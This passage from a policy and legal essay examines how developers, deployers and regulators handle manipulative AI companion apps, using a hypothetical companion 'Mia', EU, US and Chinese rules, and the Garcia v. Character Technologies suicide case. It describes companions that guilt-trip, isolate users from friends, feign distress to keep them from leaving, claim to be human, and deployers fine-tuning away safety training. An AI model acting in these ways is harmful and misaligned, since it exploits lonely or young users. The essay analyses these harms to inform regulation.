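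PIRG found the problem by buying a toy and talking to it. OpenAI's current policy bars people from using its services for "unsolicited safety testing", which, read strictly, could include what PIRG did. OpenAI may not intend to apply the clause to consumer groups, and it acted quickly on PIRG's findings. But its own monitoring had missed the problem, or at least had not stopped it, so OpenAI should explicitly exempt outside testers.

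### What licences and training can do for open weights

A developer that releases weights can attach a licence, but the terms vary widely. Meta's licence for Llama 4 comes with an acceptable use policy that forbids users to exploit children, deceive people or present the model's output as human-written. The policy has no rule about companions, memory or outreach. If a deployer breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require the deployer to delete its copy. DeepSeek released V3.2 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow almost any use, so the developers would have little to enforce against a manipulative app.

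There appears to be no public case of a developer enforcing an open-weight licence against a companion product. Character.AI, which used Llama and faced lawsuits over harm to children, would have been an obvious candidate. But the developer doesn't see the conversations, would have to prove which model the product runs on, and might spend a year in court while the deployer switched to another model. A company that hosts open models for paying customers is better placed to act because it can read its logs and turn off the service, but deployers with their own hardware don't need a hosting company.

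Training a model to resist manipulative instructions builds the resistance into the weights, so deployers receive it with the model. It also works when no reviewer is reading. Such training may be why GPT-5.4 resisted manipulative instructions better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in Yue and colleagues' simulations.

The deployer of an open-weight model can undo such training. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to help people acquire chemical weapons until someone fine-tunes it to comply. Undoing training against clingy messages should be no harder. Some deployers would do it unintentionally, by fine-tuning on replies that kept users talking.

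Even if the deployer leaves the training intact, it can't stop manipulation that no single request reveals. A model that receives an instruction to write a friendly goodnight has nothing to refuse, and it has no information about the scorer that will choose among its drafts. What training can do is make the harmful drafts rarer. Suppose it cuts the share of guilt-laden drafts from 5% to 0.5%. With eight drafts per message, the chance that at least one is guilt-laden falls from 34% to

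1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. To get back to 34%, the deployer would need about 82 drafts for every message. Training that makes a tactic ten times rarer therefore makes it roughly ten times as expensive to find by selection, which might be enough to put off a business that sends millions of messages a day. A deployer determined to send guilt-laden messages could simply write them itself.

### If a refused deployer moves to an open model

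Every measure that applies to API customers is limited because a deployer can leave for an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. The gap would matter if only the strongest models could manipulate people dangerously. A developer that discovered this ability in its own model could restrict it, but others could download a comparable model about three months later. That is barely enough time to run the twelve-week trial that would show whether the danger grows with memory and outreach.

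Companion apps probably don't need the strongest models, since Chai got large gains by adding a scorer to a small model, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. A deployer that loses its account can switch once its engineers connect another model, and it would keep Mia's persona and memories. Kumma's owners could switch models by choosing another from a menu.

Moving still takes money and work. The deployer has to rent or buy computers, or find a hosting company that will accept it, and then adjust the persona until the character sounds right again. Users who are attached to a character may notice that it has changed, and some will leave. These problems matter most to companies with investors, a brand and a place in the app stores, which probably also have the most users. Such a company might well accept a cap on unprompted messages rather than rebuild its product. But a ban by one provider would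 have made little difference to the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, who already rotated between providers.

Strict rules can also increase harm by driving deployers to less safe models. If OpenAI expelled a companion app from GPT-5.4 and it moved to DeepSeek-V3.2, the app's users would be talking to a model that follows manipulative instructions more readily, with no developer watching. If a rule halved the harm to users of the apps that stayed but raised the harm to users of the apps that left by half, it would reduce total harm only if the apps that stayed had more than half of the users. These figures are invented, and no developer has published how many deployers leave after a refusal or what they build next. Still, the example suggests that a developer should start with limits that most companies would rather accept than move, such as a cap on nightly messages, and expel only deployers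 whose products are already doing serious harm.

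## What do regulators require of developers and deployers?

A deployer can avoid a developer's terms by switching to another model, but it can't avoid the law that way. The EU's AI Act assigns duties mostly according to who supplied the model, who built the product around it and how much computing power went into training. Some American and Chinese rules instead apply to products that behave like a friend or partner, whichever model they run on.

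### Who is a provider and who is a deployer in the EU

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. GPT-5.1 is a model, and Tolan, the companion app that Portola built on it, is a system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. So Portola is also a provider, but of a system.

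The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

| Example | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, which trained GPT-5.1 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Portola, which built Tolan on GPT-5.1 | Provider of an AI system (a "downstream provider") |
| An employer that offers its staff a ready-made wellness companion | Deployer |
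| Someone who chats with Mia at home | Not a deployer |

It is less clear whether a deployer's duties apply to hobbyists. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, could argue that the "social experiment" was a personal project and so those duties never applied.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

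A second ban, with the same condition about harm, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, though a lawyer might argue that an isolated person is in a specific social situation.

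Both bans apply to whoever markets or uses the system, which in Mia's case is the company that makes the app. Suppose Mia talks a user out of cancelling by describing how empty the evenings will be. The technique is probably manipulative, but the harm may be a few more months of a €10 subscription, which a court could easily find too small. If Mia spent half a year turning the user against every friend they had, the harm would be much greater but also much harder to prove, since each message might look innocent. The Act's preamble does mention harm that accumulates over time, in connection with the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

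It is unclear whether the ban covers an engagement scorer that learned to favour guilt-inducing messages because they get replies. The law firm Freshfields reports the Commission's view that a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence behaviour or objectively aims to do so, and that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The deployer designed the scorer to influence behaviour, but not through guilt. The case against the deployer would be much stronger if it had noticed the pattern and left the scorer running.

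The EU's newest ban deals with this problem more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, prohibits AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider has broken this rule if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards, even if it never intended them. Someone who uses the system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose. Under a similar test for manipulation, a regulator would not need to establish what the scorer was for. It could ask whether guilt-laden messages were foreseeable, reproduce them, and check what the company had done to prevent them. But regulators can tell whether an image shows a naked person, and they have no comparable standard for guilt in a message.

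### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

Mia's maker needs details of a developer's manipulation test to judge whether the test covers its product. According to *Recital 101*, in the Act's preamble, companies need a good understanding of a model before they can build on it. But Article 53 requires the developer to keep different documents for different readers.

*Article 53*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the file for regulators to include the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The documents for companies that build on the model have to explain its capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII*, on the same site, lists their minimum contents, which include a general description of the model and practical details such as input formats and how to integrate it, but not evaluation results.

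A developer could therefore meet the minimum without telling Mia's maker that its test involved strangers, one short chat and no memory. People could disagree about whether a gap in the test counts as a limitation of the model. Suppliers of car parts give buyers much more information in their safety manuals.

Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) excludes models from this exemption if their licences require extra permission above a certain number of users. That seems to rule out models under Meta's Llama licence, which requires it of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The MIT licence on DeepSeek-V3.2 has no such restriction.

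### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

Developers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how, and following it is the simplest way to show compliance.

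The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same risks. The Code mainly covers influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it might apply to an app with a million users but probably not to one that badly hurt a dozen people.

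According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories to the Code must repeat the full risk assessment, even after release, if the way AI systems use or integrate the model changes substantially, or if they expect it to. So if, within a year, most companion apps built on a model gained memory that spans months, its developer would seem to need a new assessment. Google's framework has no such trigger. The Code also requires safety margins in case tests fail to bring out everything the model can do.

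Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission and the Code's signatories met to discuss test scenarios for harmful manipulation, including scenarios set in third-party applications and AI agents. With such scenarios, a developer's own tests could cover a product like Mia, but the meeting produced no binding requirement.

Under EU law, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The developer must prove this, and the European Commission won't accept safeguards as evidence. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Because the argument concerns capabilities in general, a developer that proved only that its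 model was poor at manipulation would still have to assess the model's other systemic risks.

Some of the models that matter most for companion apps fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens of training data. For DeepSeek-V3, on which V3.2 builds, that gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

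or about a third of the threshold. V3.2 had some further training, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁵. This is the model that became more manipulative in Yue and colleagues' simulations when the instructions encouraged it. GPT-J, the model in Chai's experiments, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. That is below even the 10²³ at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would need grounds to compare it with the most advanced ones.

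### Why memory, a persona and outreach don't make a deployer a model provider

A company that changes somebody else's model can become the provider of the changed model and take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this applies only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that training the changed model uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

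Memory, a persona and outreach leave the model's parameters unchanged, so adding them uses no training compute, however much they alter what users experience. The model uses a lot of compute to write Mia's messages, but none of that is training.

Fine-tuning does count, but hardly any deployer will do enough of it. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a deployer retrains the whole model, the size is the same as before, so the deployer would need more than a third as much data as the developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. If a million users each exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with their companions, it would take

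5 × 10¹² ÷ (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 500 days

to produce that much text. Even Chai's 24 million training examples, at 500 tokens each, would come to only 12 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the original data. And Chai used them to train a scorer, which wouldn't modify the main model at all.

A deployer that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute can instead use a fixed figure, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become model providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

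The Commission chose a relative compute threshold because it expects a change of that size to alter the model noticeably, and because a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. It describes the test as forward-looking and may revise it. The test's weakness is that changes that use little compute can still have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques such as tool use and scaffolding, most of which improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

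The one-third threshold is only an indication, and the formal test is whether a change to the model is significant. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a single note made some models far less cautious, which could support treating memory as a significant change. But a note in a database leaves the model itself unchanged, so a regulator would have to stretch the guidelines to apply them to memory.

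In one unusual case, a deployer can become a model provider without training a model. If a developer makes its model available only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties. A European companion app company that ignored such a restriction would have to provide documentation for a model it did not help train.

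### The duties that remain

Mia's maker is still the provider of a system, so the ban on manipulation and Article 50 both apply. Article 50 requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introduction to the Act, links this duty to the risk of impersonation and deceit. A character that tells a user it is "fully flesh and blood", as one on Nastia did, makes compliance difficult, even if a notice elsewhere in the app contradicts it.

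Most companion apps probably fall outside the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems, but an app that analyses voices might not. The high-risk list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. An app that notes that a user seems sad might be covered if it infers this from a tremor in the user's voice, but not if it infers it from what the user typed. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027.

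The developer's duties also continue after a deployer changes the model. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a model fine-tuned below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that it is usually the original developer, unless the deployer sells the modified model under its own name. The Act doesn't oblige deployers to tell developers about their changes, so a developer may have to keep accurate documents about changes it doesn't know about. Orrick advises developers to require reports and audit rights by contract.

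### Who enforces the Act

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, access their models and order recalls. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission can't yet enforce all of the rules on some older models that companion apps may still use.

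Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with some exceptions. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect offices, order companies to explain their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

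The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the app and the model. National authorities supervise Tolan, while the AI Office supervises the OpenAI model inside it. If Tolan behaved badly because of both the model and Portola's memory system, no single regulator would be responsible for the whole problem. Replika is even harder to assign to a regulator, because it mixes its own models with other companies'. The AI Office has a good reason to specialise in models, since few national authorities could test a frontier model. But this splits oversight between the model and the product, and the developer's tests are also weakest where the two meet.

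### Laws that apply because of the features

New York and California regulate AI companions directly. New York's law, article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition does not depend on the amount of computing behind the system. Mia does all three when she asks how the interview went.

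California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a broader definition. It covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A product can have that capability even if its maker designed it for something else.

The two laws also differ in their exemptions. New York exempts systems "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help, which might cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, which might not cover ChatGPT because many people also use it for other things.

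The New York and California laws both place the duties on the operator. New York defines the operator as whoever operates or provides the companion for a user, and California as whoever makes the platform available to a user in the state. Mia's maker fits both definitions. A developer that only provides a model through an API probably fits neither, though it would be the operator of its own chatbot. The table gives the main terms of both laws as enacted in 2025.

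| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | Everyone, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person |
| Extra rules for minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A protocol for detecting it and referring users to help | A published protocol, with yearly reports to the state from July 2027 |
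| Limits on memory or outreach | None | None |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Memory and unprompted questions help bring a product under New York's law, but the law doesn't restrict either one. The three-hour reminders are better suited to long sessions than to influence that builds gradually over short ones. A user who talks to Mia for ten minutes, five times a day, accumulates 75 hours of conversation in 90 days without triggering a reminder. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision.

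Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, addresses the techniques that companion apps use more directly. For minors, it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as prompting a user to come back for emotional support or feigning distress when the user wants to leave. The first example could cover Mia's message at nine, if the user were 15. The second describes some of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on popular apps. A regulator would need to show only that the app used the technique, without having to meet the EU's requirement of significant harm. But this approach would also restrict some messages that are kind, and it doesn't protect adults.

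China proposed more ambitious rules in December 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would forbid providers from designing services to addict users or replace human contact, and from using "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and apps couldn't obstruct them from leaving. Providers would have to carry out a security assessment once they reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final terms may differ.

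The Chinese assessment would examine the product as people use it, and would be required once the product has enough users. Tolan has more than 200,000 monthly users worldwide and would need an assessment if all of them were in China. In the EU, Tolan is too small to interest the AI Office, and Portola does no training that would make it a model provider. But China's internet rules also serve censorship, and an assessment that gives the state a detailed view of intimate conversations creates its own risk of manipulation.

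### The dispute over exemptions

Exemptions from AI chatbot safety laws may matter more than the duties those laws impose. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes technology companies trying to shape state laws to exclude some of their main products. According to the report, Google helps write such laws while pushing for loopholes.

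Some exemptions are arguably reasonable. A bank's chatbot that remembers a customer's last complaint and asks whether they are still upset isn't a companion in any useful sense. But much of the emotional use of AI probably happens on general assistants, and if they were exempt, the law would not cover that use. An exemption based on how a company markets its product would also still apply if an update gave a general assistant memory and a persona.

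Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against broad rules. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent cases establish a need for regulation, but objects to copying remedies from social media, such as age checks for every user, content restrictions and bans for minors. Ambrose argues that age checks make companies collect more personal data and that bans also cut children off from what is useful. With nearly 100 chatbot bills before state legislatures by August 2026, Ambrose also expects a patchwork of laws that would be costly to follow without protecting children much.

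Ambrose prefers to give parents the controls. A parent would mark a device once as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Ambrose also supports clear definitions with exemptions, and rules for conversations in which a child talks about suicide. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off push notifications, which would in effect let them switch off a chatbot's outreach. Ambrose considers the bill flawed but likes these controls.

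Ambrose's advice to legislators not to make a scapegoat of sycophancy fits the results of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, in which the flattering chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives only slightly. The warning against relying on labels also seems right for companion apps, since most users already know that they are talking to an AI. But parental controls can't help a lonely adult, and the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt sadder about parting from their chatbots as the weeks went by. Parents also can't see or turn off an engagement scorer. The patchwork argument is strongest against laws with conflicting definitions, and one national law could address it with either strict or loose rules.

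### Three ways to regulate what deployers change

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the risks of one company modifying another's model. Their definition of a modification includes scaffolding, so unlike the Commission's compute test, it covers Mia's memory and timer.

Regulators could directly require deployers to register, test their products or report incidents. Regulators could then act against a dangerous product without waiting for the developer. But there are thousands of deployers, many of them tiny. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and those with only API access may be unable to find the risks they have created.

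Regulators could instead make developers responsible for foreseeable changes that deployers make to their models. Developers might have to test likely modifications, check their customers' identities or leave a wider safety margin. This would be easier to enforce because there are few developers, and they have more money and expertise than deployers. But many of these measures don't work for open-weight models, and a developer that fears penalties may forbid useful changes or keep people's conversations for longer than it should. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to make the changes it isn't allowed to make.

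The remaining approach is to pass no new regulation and instead clarify how existing liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This costs little and avoids rules against harms that never happen. But guidance is easy to ignore. Lawsuits come only after the damage is done, and the injured person may lack the technical information to prove who caused it.

Williams and colleagues recommend a sequence that draws on all three. Governments should publish guidance now, and any regulation of developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Meanwhile, governments should watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate the deployers most likely to cause it. This order seems sensible for dangers such as weapons, where a few powerful models matter most. It suits companion apps less well, because the developer may be unable to see the dangerous part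 of the product, and governments would be waiting for evidence of harm that is slow to appear and hard to trace.

Drug regulation offers a model for regulating changes to a product that another company developed. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and Britain, a drug maker can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for a change that could affect safety or effectiveness. Under similar rules for AI, a deployer might only have to notify the regulator of a new hobby for Mia, but would need approval to switch on outreach.

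Aviation regulation is a closer match for the problem of memory and personas, because the regulator considers the part and the aircraft together. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. Very extensive changes may require a new type certificate, as a new aircraft would.

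Both comparisons depend on an original drug or aircraft that regulators have already approved, which gives a later company something definite to compare its version with. No EU regulator approves a language model before release, and there is no accepted measure of manipulation that could take the place of a drug's strength. The comparisons are still useful for deciding what should trigger a review. In both industries, a change needs review if it could affect safety, regardless of how much it cost to make.

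Williams and colleagues sketch a test for deployers that follows this principle. It would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A deployer would then have duties if it had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly, or had another reason, such as an explicit warning from the developer, to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The deployer would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable, for instance because the developer's safety case still held, or that it had reduced the risk by other means.

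Mia's maker hasn't weakened any safeguards, so its duties would depend largely on what the developer had told it. If the developer had warned that months of memory and unprompted messages could make the model dangerously manipulative, the maker would have to register and produce evidence. If the developer had given no warning, the maker could plausibly claim it had no reason to worry. Developers would have a commercial reason to stay silent, because a warning would impose costs on their customers. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to publish the configurations it tested and treating any major departure from them as a reason for the deployer to check.

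Williams and colleagues also suggest that deployers could be exempt if the developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk, even with its safeguards removed. The developer's claim about its model would then have legal force even for products the developer has never seen. For manipulation, the exemption would be safe only if the developer had tested the model with the kinds of memory, persona and outreach that deployers add.

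## Who is responsible when such a system manipulates someone?

Regulators write these rules mainly to prevent harm. If a companion app hurts someone, that person or their family may want compensation, and a court has to decide which company owes it. An American judge came close to deciding whether a supplier of the underlying technology can also be liable, but the case ended before trial.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

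In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February, aged 14. Her account appears in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to assume that her allegations were true.

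Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. According to Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In their last conversation, he promised to "come home" to the character, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible.

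Garcia objected to the app's design as well as these messages. Characters appeared to type, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted they were real people. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticised memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA, which Google refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left that November, and Garcia alleged that they had first built Character.AI's model at Google. In 2023, Google began supplying the cloud computing and chips that ran the model. In 2024, the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the model and rehired both founders.

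### When the supplier of a part is liable for the whole

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. But under Florida law, the supplier of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component was defective and caused the harm.
2. The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

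This rule protects most suppliers of ordinary parts. A company that makes sound bolts isn't liable for a badly designed ladder unless it helped to design the ladder. Some cooperation between supplier and manufacturer is normal and doesn't always make the supplier liable. In an earlier case, a court found that a supplier who had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn had not participated enough to be liable.

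In May 2025, the judge let Garcia's claim against Google as a component supplier proceed. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner. Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had used only technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services.

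The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's own research into the dangers of its models supported the allegation of knowledge. The allegation of substantial help was supported by Google having tailored its services to Character.AI's needs, whereas Twitter, in an earlier case, had offered everyone the same services.

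According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic, while Google denied designing or managing the app or any part of it. The judge dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The ruling probably wouldn't be much help to a user harmed by Mia against an ordinary API developer, which sells the same access to almost everyone and would normally have no part in designing a deployer's memory or outreach features. The user would therefore have to show that the model itself was defective. A developer of downloadable weights might argue that it had only made technology public, but that argument is weaker than it looks because Mia's maker would be running the developer's actual model, not something similar.

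### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public, and the defendants admitted no liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

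So no jury decided whether the model was defective, whether Google had supplied a component, or whether the app had caused Setzer's death. The judge also left open whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, which Character.AI had argued would defeat the whole case. However, Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* quotes the judge's finding that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which suggests a way around that defence. A user harmed by Mia could similarly complain about the memory, timer and scorer instead of any particular sentence.

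No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether a company that only supplies a model is liable for someone else's app. Most of the new lawsuits concern chatbots that developers run themselves. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counted more than 20 against OpenAI by June, including one from the state of Florida, and reported that courts had rejected defences based on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. In November, a couple's product liability case against Google over Gemini on their daughter's school laptop reached a federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Courts in these cases could decide when a chatbot is defective, but they won't need to divide responsibility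 between a developer and a separate deployer.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European courts may reach that question sooner. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Manufacturers are liable even if they weren't careless, but the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

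The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive takes effect through national laws, which may be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament.

| Who | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Mia's maker | Manufacturer of the app, also liable for defective components that it builds in |
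| The developer of a model on a paid API | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model is defective and makes the app defective |
| A developer that releases free, open-source weights outside any commercial activity | Not covered, so Mia's maker alone is liable for defects in the model |
| A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells the result | Manufacturer of the modified model, if the change is substantial |
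| A hobbyist who runs an agent privately | Not covered, though national negligence law may apply |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Mia's maker therefore couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the scorer had learned on its own to favour guilt. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

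It is harder to decide whether the model is also defective. Suppose it writes guilt-laden messages only occasionally, but Mia's scorer selects them whenever they appear. A court might consider the original rate unsafe for a model that companion apps commonly use, or it might find that the model was safe until the scorer selected those messages. A component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would surely raise this defence and would often be right.

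The directive covers a narrow range of damage, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. If Mia isolated a user who then developed clinical depression, the user might have a claim. If she guilt-tripped the same user into paying for another year, or changed their vote, the directive would offer no remedy.

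The user with depression would struggle to prove that five months of mild remarks caused the depression. But under the directive, a court can order a company to hand over evidence, such as the scorer's logs, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the user shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

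If both Mia's maker and the developer are liable, the user can recover the full amount from either one, and the companies can argue afterwards about who pays what. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the user, though a developer's usage policy may help it recover money from the deployer.

### Modified and open-source models under the directive

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the European Union's directive has its own test. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the level of risk. The amount of computing used doesn't matter. A deployer that retrained a downloaded model on a few thousand clingy replies could therefore become its manufacturer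 under liability law, even though the retraining would fall far below the AI Act's computing threshold for becoming a model provider.

The same test could bring an old app under the new rules. Suppose Mia's maker launched the app in 2025 without outreach and turns outreach on in 2027. If that is a substantial modification, the result counts as a new product under the preamble. An AI system's continuous learning can also be a substantial modification, so a growing memory might eventually bring the app under the new rules too, though a court would have to decide when.

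The exemption for open-source software may not cover every model whose weights are released for free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially, which would end the exemption. The preamble lists software supplied for money or personal data as commercial but doesn't cover free releases that promote something else. It also describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and share, so Meta's Llama licence, which has restrictions, might not qualify.

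Some EU lawmakers want further rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. But the parliament is divided. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member's comparison with a phone charger that explodes at home, which nobody would call innovative.

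### One case in three versions

The law may excuse someone who deserves blame or charge someone who doesn't. To separate the moral question from the legal one, suppose Mia makes small remarks against a user's friends over five months, mostly on evenings when the user feels low. Nobody asked for this, but the scorer favours the remarks because the user always answers them. The user stops seeing the friends and becomes seriously depressed.

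Who is responsible may depend on how Mia runs. A company could build her on a monitored API or on downloaded weights. A hobbyist could also run the same software at home on downloaded weights and let Mia message his sister, who has agreed to try it. The table compares five common grounds for holding someone responsible.

| Ground | App on a monitored API | Same app on downloaded weights | Hobbyist's private agent |
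|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The company runs the scorer, and the developer can cut it off | The company, after the developer's decision to release | The hobbyist, after the developer's decision to release |
| Knowledge | The company has the full log, the developer has part of it | The company | The hobbyist, if he reads his sister's messages |
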